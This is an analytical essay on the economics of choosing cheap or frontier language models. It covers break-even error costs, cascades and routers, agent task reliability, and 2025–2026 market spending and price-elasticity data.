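Claude Sonnet 4.6's five-point lead over Haiku 4.5 through the API could be worth a lot to one customer and nothing to another, depending on how much more Sonnet costs and how much harm a wrong answer does.

### What a mistake has to cost

Suppose a cheap model costs *c* per task and succeeds with probability *p*, while a dearer one costs *C* and succeeds with probability *P*. If each mistake costs the customer *L*, the average total cost of a task is c + (1 − p)L with the cheap model and C + (1 − P)L with the dearer one. The dearer model is the better buy when

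(P − p) × L > C − c

Suppose a light model costs $0.002 per task and succeeds 95% of the time, while a flagship costs $0.08 and succeeds 97% of the time. The flagship costs 7.8 cents more per task and prevents, on average, one mistake in every 50 tasks. It is therefore worth the extra money only if a mistake costs more than $0.078 / 0.02 = $3.90.

In the office with a thousand emails, a misfiled email costs a dollar, so on these figures the light model is the better choice. But sorting a short email costs much less than eight cents, even on a flagship. At the December list prices, Claude Fable 5.2 costs about half a cent more per email than Claude Haiku 5.5. If Fable were two percentage points more accurate, it would be worth the extra money once a mistake cost more than 24 cents. But the gap is probably much smaller on such an easy task. If Haiku got 99.5% of the emails right and Fable got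 99.7%, the break-even cost of a mistake would be $2.37. That is more than the dollar a mistake costs the office, so it should choose Haiku.

Checking a contract involves far more text. Say it costs 50 times as much as the invented task, or $0.10 with the light model and $4 with the flagship. With the same success rates, the break-even cost is $195. An overlooked clause that renews the contract for another year could easily cost more than that, so the flagship is the better buy. But if a lawyer will read the contract anyway, most of the model's mistakes will do little damage, and the light model may be enough for a first pass.

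In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) use the same kind of rule and add the costs of waiting and of a model declining to answer. Waiting can cost more than tokens, since ten seconds of a clerk's time at $30 an hour costs about eight cents. They found that reasoning models were better value on difficult mathematics questions once a mistake cost more than one cent. They advise businesses that automate meaningful work to use the most powerful model available, because errors will probably cost more than tokens.

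That advice suits hard questions better than easy ones. If reasoning adds a fifth of a cent to the cost of a question and 20 percentage points to accuracy, the break-even cost of a wrong answer is one cent. If it adds only a tenth of a point, the break-even cost is $2.

### Small models on real requests

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) measured how often small models could replace large ones on about a million queries. Half were real ChatGPT prompts from WildChat, a public collection. Most of the rest were reasoning questions, largely in science, computing and mathematics, and about 38,500 came from academic exams. Small models were those that used at most 20 billion parameters per token. For the ChatGPT prompts, an AI judge compared each model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and a win or a tie counted as a success.

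The best small model of 2025, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 71.3% of the queries, compared with 48.7% for the best of 2024 and 23.2% for the best of 2023. It did much better on the chat prompts (88.9%) than on the reasoning questions (64.9%). Its chat score was about level with those of the flagship models of the time, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranged from 81.9% to 89.5%.

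The paper's headline figure is higher, at 88.7%, but it is the share of queries that at least one of more than 20 small models solved. Some of those successes must be luck. If each of 20 models independently had a 20% chance that the judge would accept its mediocre answer, at least one would succeed 98.8% of the time (1 − 0.8²⁰). A customer who has to pick a model before seeing the judge's verdicts should expect a rate closer to 71.3%.

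The table shows GPT-OSS-120B's results in several subjects, on the chat prompts and on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level exam questions.

| Subject | Chat prompts | Graduate-level questions |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 93.4% | 72.8% |
| Business and finance | 89.3% | 52.5% |
| Office and administrative work | 88.5% | 44.8% |
| Law | 87.1% | 43.6% |
| Arts, design and media | 84.8% | 36.2% |

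The chat column is more lenient than the exam column because a chat reply only had to be as good as Qwen's, while an exam answer had to be right. Even so, the small model's weakness in academic law barely shows in its answers to the legal questions people actually asked.

The judge is the weakest part of the study. The paper names GPT-4o as the judge in one place and Qwen3-235B in another. If Qwen was comparing other models' replies with its own, it may have favoured its own, and either judge could have missed factual errors in a fluent reply. The queries were also single text questions with no follow-ups, and the chat prompts were all in English. GPT-OSS-120B is still large in some respects. It has about 120 billion parameters in total, and the researchers ran it on an Apple computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, which few offices provide to every employee.

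Tests from 2026 cover longer office work, and the cheaper model in them is usually GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, rather than a light model. One of them uses the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, which has 1,250 assignments and more than 75,000 marking criteria. When Artificial Analysis ran its version in July, Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of the criteria and GLM-5.2 met 91.0%. But Fable met every criterion in only 14.2% of the assignments, and it cost about $18.90 per assignment. A law firm would have to check either model's work, so it may not gain much by paying for the better one.

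The gap was wider on AA-Briefcase, the test of long business projects. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Fable 5 scored 1,587 Elo points and GLM-5.2 scored 1,266. On the usual Elo scale, judges would prefer Fable's work about 86% of the time. GLM's documents may still be usable for tasks that don't require the best available work, such as a memo to three colleagues.

Training can also make a cheaper model better at one kind of work. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* describes giving GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2's predecessor, extra training on legal assignments. The trained model met 91.3% of Harvey's criteria, more than Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 at high effort settings. Harvey wrote the benchmark and pays for the models its product uses, so it has an interest in a cheap model doing well.

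### Letting the small model go first

A customer with a mixture of easy and hard requests can use both kinds of model. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and a check decides whether to keep its answer or hand the request to a dearer model. If the cascade hands on a fraction *e* of requests and each check costs *k*, then

cost per task = c + eC + k

With the invented prices used earlier and e = 0.2, the two models together cost 0.002 + 0.2 × 0.08 = $0.018 per task. Adding a check that costs as much as the light model brings the total to $0.02, a quarter of the flagship's price.

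The number of mistakes a cascade makes depends on how many of the light model's mistakes the check catches. The light model gets 50 of every 1,000 tasks wrong. Suppose that 40 of those mistakes are among the 200 tasks that the cascade passes to the flagship. The flagship corrects 20 of them and makes one new mistake on the other 160 tasks. That leaves 31 mistakes: the 10 that the check missed, the 20 that the flagship didn't correct, and the new one.

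| | Cost of 1,000 tasks | Mistakes | Best choice if a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light model alone | $2 | 50 | less than about $0.95 |
| Cascade | $20 | 31 | about $0.95 to $60 |
| Flagship alone | $80 | 30 | more than $60 |

If the check were useless and the cascade passed 200 tasks to the expensive model at random, it would leave 46 mistakes and never be the best choice, whatever a mistake cost. The saving also depends on the price difference. If the cheap model costs half as much as the expensive one, a cascade saves money only when it passes on fewer than half of the tasks, even if checking is free.

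The flagship in the example fails on half of the mistakes it receives because the same requests tend to be difficult for different models. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) uses this overlap by letting the small model decline a request outright when the large one would probably decline it too. On average, this cut costs by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%, while the share of unanswered requests, which in an office would go to the clerk, rose by 4.1%.

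A router chooses a model for each request before any model answers. This avoids paying for a wasted first attempt, but the router has to estimate difficulty from the request alone, and a short question can be very hard. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) calculated that a perfect router, which chose the right model for every query, could match the best single model at 85% lower cost. In *LLMRouterBench* (2026), the best real routers saved much less, cutting costs by up to 31.7% while matching GPT-5, the strongest single model in the test. Several routers could not match GPT-5 at all, and a commercial one from OpenRouter performed 24.7% worse, even though it had more models to choose from.

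Routers save the most money when the customer can accept slightly worse answers. *Routing Should Pay for Itself* (2026) set different quality targets for a range of routers. Many halved the cost when the target was 90% of the best single model's quality. When the target was to match that model, several saved almost nothing, and the paper's own router saved about 6%.

An older router, RouteLLM, chose between GPT-4 and the cheaper Mixtral-8x7B, and its developers advertised savings of more than half. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) reports that RouteLLM cut costs by a factor of 3.66 on a test of open-ended chat while keeping about 95% of GPT-4's score. On school mathematics, it cut costs by a factor of only 1.49 and kept about 87% of GPT-4's score.

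The best router for a customer can depend on how much they care about cost. *LLMRouter* (2026) compared 11 routers, giving cost a different weight in each comparison. The router that ranked first on general language tasks when only quality counted fell to tenth when cost mattered most. In the same study, always using the largest model cost the most and gave only mediocre results. Smaller models solved many of the queries that the largest one got wrong.

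Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a router that picked the right model 80% of the time and found that it would cut costs by 59%. Their simulation sends every misrouted query to the large model, so routing errors raise costs but never cause wrong answers. In practice, when a router sends the small model a question that is too hard for it, the user will often get a wrong answer.

Someone also has to collect the data to train a router, usually by running several models on the same requests and grading the answers. If that cost $1,000 and the router saved six cents a task, the customer would need about 17,000 tasks to break even. The office with a thousand emails a week would take about four months to reach that number, and several new models would have come out by then. RouteLLM could switch to a new pair of models without retraining, but it worked less well when the quality gaps between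 the new models followed a different pattern.

### Long tasks

An agent that handles a complaint may have to find the order, read the refund policy, issue the refund and write to the customer. An early mistake can spoil every later step. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 97% per step, it will do so only 22% of the time, so a two-point gap per step becomes a gap of nearly 40 points over the whole task. This calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes the agent never recovers from a mistake, but a stronger model may also be better at recovering.

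If someone can recognise a failed attempt and start again, the customer pays

cost per completed task = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / chance of success

At the invented prices of $0.002 and $0.08 per step, a 50-step attempt costs $0.10 with the light model and $4 with the flagship. If a program can check the result for free, each completed task costs 46 cents with the light model and about $6.60 with the flagship. But if a person paid $30 an hour has to check each attempt, the flagship becomes cheaper once a check takes more than about four minutes. Max Weinbach, the analyst who defended paying for frontier models, similarly told Fast Company that running a small model six times may cost practically nothing, but the user still has to put up with five failures.

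A more expensive model may also need fewer tokens. Composio's *Fable 5 vs. GLM-5.2 on real-world agentic tasks* compared the two models on tasks that involved calling other programs. Fable usually chose the right tool the first time, while GLM made extra searches and retries. Fable finished in half the time and at 80% of the token cost, although Composio says the difference would barely matter in a single chat exchange.

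A model can also cost less to use than its list prices suggest. Meta's light model Muse Ember has the same list prices as Claude Haiku 5.5, but Alamo (2026), in *You Probably Don't Need the Newest AI Model*, reported Meta's claim that Ember matches Haiku on the Intelligence Index at about a third of the cost per task.

Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, publishes costs per task for a benchmark built from its users' coding sessions. The table gives some of the results.

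| Model and effort setting | Score | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, max | 72.9% | 63,842 | $18.02 |
| Claude Fable 5, low | 64.2% | 18,882 | $5.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 63.8% | 77,370 | $7.59 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | 15,152 | $0.55 |

Fable costs more per token than Opus, but on its low setting it scored slightly higher, used a quarter of the tokens and cost less overall. Composer scored nearly as high as both for a tenth of the price or less. If the score fairly estimates the chance of success, switching from Composer to Fable on max saves money when a failed task costs more than about $180, or two hours of a programmer's time at $90 an hour. Composer is Cursor's own model, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* points out that Cursor has an incentive to make it look like the cheapest choice.

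Using one model is also simpler. AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks* (2026) describes a programmer's attempts to have a strong model plan a job and a cheap one carry it out. Opus 4.7 working alone scored 97 out of 100 in 18 minutes for about $4, and no combination was both cheaper and as good. The only combination worth considering gave part of GPT-5.4's work to a cheaper model, which cut the cost from about $16 to between $1 and $3 but lowered the score by three points. Zellinger and Thomson also found that a single large model often beat a cascade when a mistake cost as little as ten cents.

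These arguments for frontier models apply mostly to hard or long tasks. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks but doesn't find it noticeably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes.

### Trials at Cursor and Harvey

Dividing work between strong and cheap models worked better for Cursor than for AkitaOnRails, on a much larger job. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes how Cursor had groups of agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. (凤凰网's *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了* (2026) describes the task as building a web browser, but that was an earlier Cursor project.) Planner agents split the job into small pieces, and worker agents wrote the code. Cursor then tested the program on many database queries the agents had never seen.

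The four main combinations of models passed 73% to 85% of the tests after four hours, and all eventually passed every test. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the cost of each combination, along with two solo runs that Cursor graded only informally.

| Planner | Worker | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
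| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (informal) | Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Claude Fable 5 (informal) | Claude Fable 5 | $20,057 |

In Cursor's runs with Opus as the planner, replacing the Opus workers with Composer cut the cost by about 74%. This is a fairer comparison than the one in Cursor's post between the cheapest run and the GPT-5.5 run, which cost nearly eight times as much but also had a different planner. Workers used most of the tokens in every run, so their price had the largest effect on the total cost. The Composer workers in the cheapest run cost $411, while the GPT-5.5 workers cost $9,373.

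Lin argues that a large job needs a frontier model for only a few steps, such as dividing up the work and making the main design decisions, and that a cheaper model can then follow detailed instructions. This probably works best for jobs like SQLite, which had right and wrong answers and came with an unusually complete manual of 835 pages. Few offices have instructions that detailed for tasks such as handling a complaint. Cursor stood to gain from the result because it sells Composer. According to The Decoder, Elon Musk's SpaceX recently bought Cursor's parent company, and Grok, which produced the second-cheapest run, is another Musk product.

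Harvey has taken a similar approach to legal work. According to 凤凰网's retelling of a July Wall Street Journal report, the company uses GLM-5.2 for everyday tasks and gives it a tool for calling in Fable 5 when a task seems too hard. Because the small model controls when Fable 5 is used, the saving depends on how accurately it identifies tasks it can't handle.

Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, tested an earlier version of the idea with Harvey on 100 tasks from the legal benchmark. GLM-5.1 did the work and could call Claude Opus 4.7 for advice, which it did an average of 0.83 times per task. A task passed only if the result met every criterion.

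| | Tasks passed, out of 100 | Cost of all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 alone | 12 | $121 |
| GLM-5.1 with advice from Opus 4.7 | 18 | $368 |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 14 | $954 |

Opus alone passed two more tasks than GLM alone and cost $833 more. By the break-even rule, a failed task would have to cost more than about $416 to justify that. Asking Opus for advice added six passes for $247, or about $41 each. With only 100 tasks, differences of two or even six passes could easily be due to chance, but the difference in cost is much too large for that. Fireworks earns money when customers run open-weight models on its service, and Harvey keeps more of its revenue when it spends less on models.

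Harvey still sees a use for flagship models in routine work, however. When it added Fable 5.1 to its product in September, it reported that the model was still thorough on its lowest reasoning setting while using roughly half as many output tokens. Harvey suggested that this would suit high-volume work such as reviewing agreements.

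## Which models do paying customers choose?

Harvey pays for both a cheap model and a flagship and chooses between them task by task. Purchase records show how other companies make the same choice. These records are better evidence of what customers value than Arena votes are, because buyers have to weigh quality against price. But most cover businesses that pay by the token, so they reveal little about individual subscribers. Each set of records also covers only part of the market, and the company that publishes it usually has something to sell.

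### Purchases in 2025

The most detailed study of the market is by Demirer and colleagues. They matched the models sold through OpenRouter to their scores on the Intelligence Index of the time, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but only about a tenth of OpenRouter's tokens went to models that scored above 0.6.

Customers used much better models for some kinds of work than for others. Weighted by tokens, the models' average score was 0.51 for programming, 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Prices varied even more. Customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation and $1.40 for search engine optimisation (writing web pages so that they appear higher in search results). Demirer and colleagues suggest that customers pay more when the stakes are high. Legal customers paid only $0.16, which doesn't fit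 that explanation, but a few large users of one cheap model may have pulled the legal average down.

Across 152 models, each extra point on the index (out of 100) was associated with a 3.9% higher input price, so a 20-point lead would roughly double the price. But the score explained only about 10% of the variation in prices, and models with similar scores could differ in price by a factor of up to 100. Much of the difference came from whether a model was open-weight, as open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same score. Demirer and colleagues round this discount to 90% in the 2026 version of the study, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*.

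If customers cared only about score and price, open-weight models should have taken over the market. Their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, but fell back to 25% by December, after xAI released a cheap, popular closed model for coding. Either the index doesn't measure something that customers value, or customers worry about open models' privacy, reputation or support.

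In *State of AI*, OpenRouter's own researchers (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found a similar share, with open-weight models at about a third of tokens by late 2025. They suggested that the market had reached an equilibrium at roughly 30%, but the share later rose. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz used a later snapshot of OpenRouter and put it at 69.1% of the tokens he could attribute to a named model. OpenRouter takes a percentage of what its customers spend, and several of the *State of AI* researchers worked at a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Both companies benefit when customers shop around among many models.

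The 2025 records also contain evidence that customers wanted better models. The price of a given level of performance fell steeply, but the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid, before discounts for cached text, stayed at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. Customers apparently used the savings to buy better models, since the score of the median token rose from 0.3 to 0.44 over the year. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model grew. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not at the frontier, seemed to bring in new work without displacing other models.

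OpenRouter's data probably overstate the popularity of cheap models. Its customers are mostly app developers, many of them at start-ups, and a company that has settled on Claude or GPT can buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Azure's customers are likely to be more established, and they shopped around less. In a typical month, more than half of them used a single model, and most of the others had over 90% of their usage on one model. Few companies divided their work among models as Harvey does. Two of the four researchers worked at Microsoft and a third had a post at Amazon, and both companies sell access to models.

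The preference for cheaper models on OpenRouter continued into 2026. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, Tunguz (2026) found that about 84% of tokens between November 2025 and May 2026 went to models with index scores more than 10% below the best. In one week of August, six models carried about 80% of the traffic he could identify. On average, they scored 77% as high as the best model and cost one-fortieth as much as Claude Fable 5. Tunguz, an investor, says more of his portfolio companies now default to smaller models. He acknowledges that the OpenRouter data exclude developers' direct sales.

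### Tokens and dollars

The corporate card company Ramp can see some of those direct sales because it handles card and bill payments for more than 50,000 businesses. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, Claude Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in its first month of data, but 11.4% of what they spent. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that Fable 5 had reached the limit of what businesses would pay for a better model.

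The gap between the two percentages reveals how much more customers paid for a token from Fable. If a group of models has a share *t* of the tokens and a share *m* of the spending, then

price relative to all other models = [m / (1 − m)] / [t / (1 − t)]

This comes to about 2 for Fable 5. The table gives the same calculation for three other cases. Two of them use data from Vercel, whose gateway connects its customers' software to models from many developers. The July figures come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and the August figures come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

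| Source | Models | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Price relative to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, July | Claude Fable 5, among Anthropic's models | 6% | 11.4% | 2.0 |
| Ramp, July | GPT-5.6 Sol, among OpenAI's models | 25% | 23% | 0.9 |
| Vercel, July | Anthropic's models, among all models | 29.8% | 65.1% | 4.4 |
| Vaughan-Nichols, August | Open-weight models, among all models | 56% | 14% | 0.13 |

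By August, open-weight models processed most of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but accounted for only about a seventh of the spending. Sol was OpenAI's flagship, yet its tokens cost slightly less than those of the company's other models. Programmers' agents may have repeatedly sent Sol the same files at the discounted rate for cached text.

Kharazian's conclusion about Fable 5 was probably premature. US export controls had kept the model off the market for three weeks until July 1, so the data cover an unusual period. On Vercel's gateway, Fable 5 took 13.2% of all spending in July, or about a fifth of spending on Anthropic's models, nearly twice the share that Ramp found. Customers who passed over Fable weren't necessarily choosing a basic model. Claude Opus 4.8 alone took 28% of spending on Anthropic's models in a July breakdown from Ramp that Willison quoted.

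Which models seem most popular can depend on whether usage is measured in tokens or dollars. Ramp's later figures show that in September, businesses sent most of their tokens to cheaper models but spent most of their money on frontier models. Ramp defines frontier models more loosely than Tunguz does, including every version of Opus, Fable and Sol. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, these models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in early September, though it was still higher than at the start of July. Kharazian (2026) later reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that frontier models, now including Astra, took 67.7% of spending in September and 69.5% in October. At 45% of tokens and 67.7% of spending, the average frontier token cost about 2.6 times as much as the average token from other models.

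Ramp sells software for managing token spending, so it benefits from reports of waste and rising bills. It notes that the businesses in its token data are slightly more technical than its customers overall, which means ordinary companies probably use Fable even less.

Vercel argues from the spending figures that customers will pay for quality, meaning work that the cheap models can't do. Anthropic received more than 60% of spending in every month that Vercel measured, and over 80% of spending on coding agents, even though customers could switch to a cheaper model on the same gateway by changing one line of code. The argument has some force, but Anthropic's high average price also reflects the models it offered. Its cheapest model in July, Haiku 4.5, cost about two-thirds of the gateway's average price, so customers who wanted something much cheaper had to use another company's models. Vercel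 also values every request at list price, which would hide any discounts that large customers negotiated.

Switching models can also take weeks of engineering. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reported an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. About 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working application during the past year. Of those, 70% said the switch took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% said it took almost no effort. If a cheaper model saved $2,000 a month but switching took $15,000 of an engineer's time, the company would need more than seven months to recover the cost. Some customers may therefore keep paying for an expensive model they would no longer choose.

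Other data from Vercel seem to contradict the survey. Cawley (2026) reported in *Teams are moving to new models* that most of the gateway's traffic ran on models less than two months old. Both findings can be true, because a company can build a new application on the latest model without changing the model in its existing ones. Of the teams that used Fable 5 in July, nine in ten had not used it before the suspension.

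### Cheaper tokens without a price cut

The effective price is the average that customers pay per token:

effective price = (share of model 1 × price of model 1) + (share of model 2 × price of model 2) + …

Suppose a company sends half of its tokens to a model that costs $2 per million and half to one that costs $0.20. Its effective price is $1.10 per million. If it cuts the expensive model's share to 30%, the effective price drops by about a third, to $0.74, even though neither list price has changed.

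Similarly, the average price on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6% in July because customers shifted to cheaper models. With June's mix of models, it would have stayed about the same. OpenAI's average price fell by 42% because 85% of its additional tokens went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family. But customers' choices had raised the gateway's average price by almost 20% in May, and it held steady in June. July's price was still about 3% higher than April's, so the three months together don't show a move towards cheaper AI.

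A quarter of teams cut their cost per token by more than 30%, and they had typically been paying far more than average. Another quarter saw their cost per token rise by at least 20%, and they had mostly been paying less than average. Teams may have been learning which tasks needed a better model. But some of this would happen anyway, because a team with an unusually expensive month is likely to have a more normal one next.

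Caching can also lower the effective price. YipitData's *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us About LLM Pricing* (2026) puts the discount on repeated text at roughly 90%. If an agent's input costs $1 per million tokens and 80% of it is repeated, the average price falls to $0.28 per million.

Among Ramp's customers, the effective price fell by 41% between March and early September, from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens. The move away from frontier models can explain only a little of this drop. If frontier tokens cost 2.6 times as much as others, a fall in their share from 53% to 45% lowers the average price by about 7%. OpenAI and Anthropic cut some list prices in August, and caching or shifts between models in the same tier could explain more of it. The average price then fell by another 21% in the month before Ramp's November report.

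YipitData, which sells this kind of market data, found much less change among large companies. It tracks businesses that reach models through cloud services such as Amazon's Bedrock, many of which spend more than $100 million a year on the cloud. Through the end of May, these customers paid about the same effective price as in January and were moving more of their tokens to expensive models. On OpenRouter, the effective price had fallen about 15% by the end of March. YipitData suggests that large companies care more about reliability, performance and trust in the supplier than about the cost of tokens. Large companies may also be slower to change, and YipitData's figures end just before the summer's complaints about AI bills.

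### Does cheaper AI increase total spending?

Developers have less reason to welcome falling prices if customers simply pocket the savings. Price elasticity, written ε here, measures the response: it is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. If ε is constant,

spending = k × price^(1 + ε)

where *k* is a constant. An elasticity of −2 means that halving the price doubles total spending, while at −0.5 the same cut reduces spending by about 29%. At exactly −1, spending stays the same. People in the AI industry often predict a large response by citing the Jevons paradox, in which a more efficient use of some resource leads people to consume more of it in total.

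The elasticity can't be calculated directly from monthly sales, because demand for AI is also growing for reasons other than price. In July, the price on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6% and volume grew by 59%, which would imply an elasticity of about −3. But in May, volume rose by 20% while the price also rose by almost 20%, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). That would imply an elasticity of about +1, meaning that higher prices led customers to buy more.

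Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by studying open-weight models, which several companies host at different prices. They compared companies hosting the same model on the same day, so changes in general demand and differences in model quality couldn't distort the result. The prices of individual models barely changed over the 27 weeks of data in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student paper from New York University (Lisk, 2026). Lisk therefore sorted each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value groups and studied the average price of each group.

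| Study | What customers choose between | Elasticity | Effect on spending if the price halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues, no allowance for differences between models | Hosts and models | −0.55 | −27% |
| Demirer and colleagues, preferred estimate | Hosts of the same model | −1.11 | +8% |
| Lisk, preferred estimate | Developers' groups of models | −0.78 | −14% |
| Lisk, smaller assumed market | Developers' groups of models | −1.10 | +7% |

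The two preferred estimates differ partly because they measure different choices. A customer who changes hosts still gets the same model, but one who moves from Anthropic's flagships to Google's may have to rewrite instructions and accept different answers. Customers should therefore respond more strongly to a host's price than to a model's. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for some customers, partly by price, which may account for some of the response to hosts' prices.

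Another complication is that the average price in each of Lisk's groups falls when customers move to a cheaper model in the group, even if no developer has cut a price, so some of the price changes result from customers' choices. Lisk used the number and quality of competing models to isolate the effect of price on demand, which works only if those competitors affect demand only through price.

Neither study establishes whether the true figure is above or below one in magnitude. The statistical uncertainty in Demirer and colleagues' estimate ranges from about −0.7 to −1.5. Lisk had to assume how many potential customers were buying AI outside OpenRouter. Assuming a total market twice OpenRouter's volume gave −0.78, and assuming one and a half times gave −1.10.

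Demirer and colleagues conclude that if customers respond only this much when they can switch to an identical product, they must respond less when the price of all AI falls, because they then have no reason to switch. A general price cut would therefore reduce total spending in the short run. The effect could be different over several years, because companies need time to find new uses for cheap tokens. In October, Kharazian found that Ramp's customers spent 1.65% more on AI while the average price was falling fast, so extra usage roughly made up for the lower prices.

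A single developer can still gain from a price cut that would hurt the industry as a whole, because it also wins customers from its rivals. Lisk's estimates suggest that these would mainly be rivals offering the same kind of model, since customers seemed to treat open-weight and proprietary models almost as separate markets. When one group of models became 10% more expensive, demand rose by about 1.3% for each other group of the same kind but by less than 0.1% for each group of the other kind. However, the data end in February 2026, several months before the release of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. According to Vercel, these were the first open-weight models to win a meaningful share of the work that customers used to give to proprietary models.

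### The backlash against "tokenmaxxing"

In the spring of 2026, some technology companies encouraged employees to use as many tokens as possible, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* that Meta rewarded token use in an internal competition. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens. This is another example of Goodhart's law, with token use as the target instead of a benchmark score. Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla compared tokenmaxxing to the old habit of judging programmers by how many lines of code they wrote.

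By July many companies were having second thoughts. Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain gave the example of a business that spends $200 a month on tokens for each of 20,000 software developers, or $4 million a month in total, which few managers had planned for. She also said many people used Claude Opus for everything, including writing emails. If so, much of the demand for flagship models came from habit, or from employees who didn't see the bill, rather than from a judgement that the work needed such a model.

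Some companies responded by looking for routers. Others told Ramp that they had set company-wide defaults to reduce the use of frontier models, because standard models still performed well and cost less. Such a default can affect a large share of spending. Kharazian (2026) found in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that Sundays accounted for only 6.3% of weekly token use in the third quarter, about the same as for ordinary card purchases. Employees apparently start most of the work themselves during office hours, so they are likely to use the company's default model.

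Several of the most vocal critics had products to promote. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, promoted his own company's approach while warning that customers of the leading models were giving up their data as well as their money. Hassan El Mghari, who called companies' spending on AI subscriptions ridiculous, works for Together AI, which supplies open-weight models.

The backlash slowed the growth of spending more than it reduced the total. In August, median spending per employee among the top 1% of spenders on Ramp fell by 9.7%, which Kharazian told Fortune (2026) was a "crack in the AI thesis", though Ramp noted that many engineers take holidays that month. In October, total AI spending reached a new peak, and the median for the top 1% was $10,200 per employee per month, up from about $7,200 in August. Because this group is small and Ramp often revises its figures, neither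 the drop nor the recovery is very reliable. The mood was gloomier outside technology. Moore (2026), in *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms*, reported a warning the same month that mainstream American companies were pulling back.

Cheaper models from China gained a lot of traffic but relatively few customers. On Vercel's gateway, the share of tokens going to open-weight models, nearly all of them Chinese, rose from 11% in April to 56% in August. But Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran such a model in June. Among Ramp's customers in August, 6.4% of the businesses that spent money on AI used a platform that offers open-weight models. Ramp thinks this overstates how many use open-weight models, because the same platforms also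 sell closed ones. But the measure would also miss a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

The choice of model also depends on the type of work. DeepSeek made its largest gains on Vercel's gateway in consumer-facing products. In July its share of the tokens used by personal assistants more than tripled, while Google's fell by more than half. The companies that build these assistants choose the model for their users, and they evidently think a cheap one is good enough for tasks like planning a meal or explaining a bill. In coding, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens, but most of the money still went to Anthropic.

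### Where the money comes from

According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from business customers. Most of these are technology, finance and technical services companies with venture capital backing. On average, a business in the top 1% therefore brings the two developers about 400 times as much revenue as a business outside it. A 10% increase in spending by the top 1% would add as much revenue as a 40% increase by the other 99%.

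Spending per employee is just as uneven. In October the median business on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee per month on AI, less than the price of a typical chatbot subscription. Businesses in the top 10% spent $801, and the median for the top 1% was about 625 times the overall median. Willison also noted that Anthropic told investors it had 6,000 customers that each spent at least $100,000 a year, or at least $600 million in total.

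Most of the money goes to programming. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. The office with a thousand emails adds very little to OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue. An AI developer that cared only about revenue would serve engineering teams first, so it is hard to blame rankings for developers' focus on frontier models.

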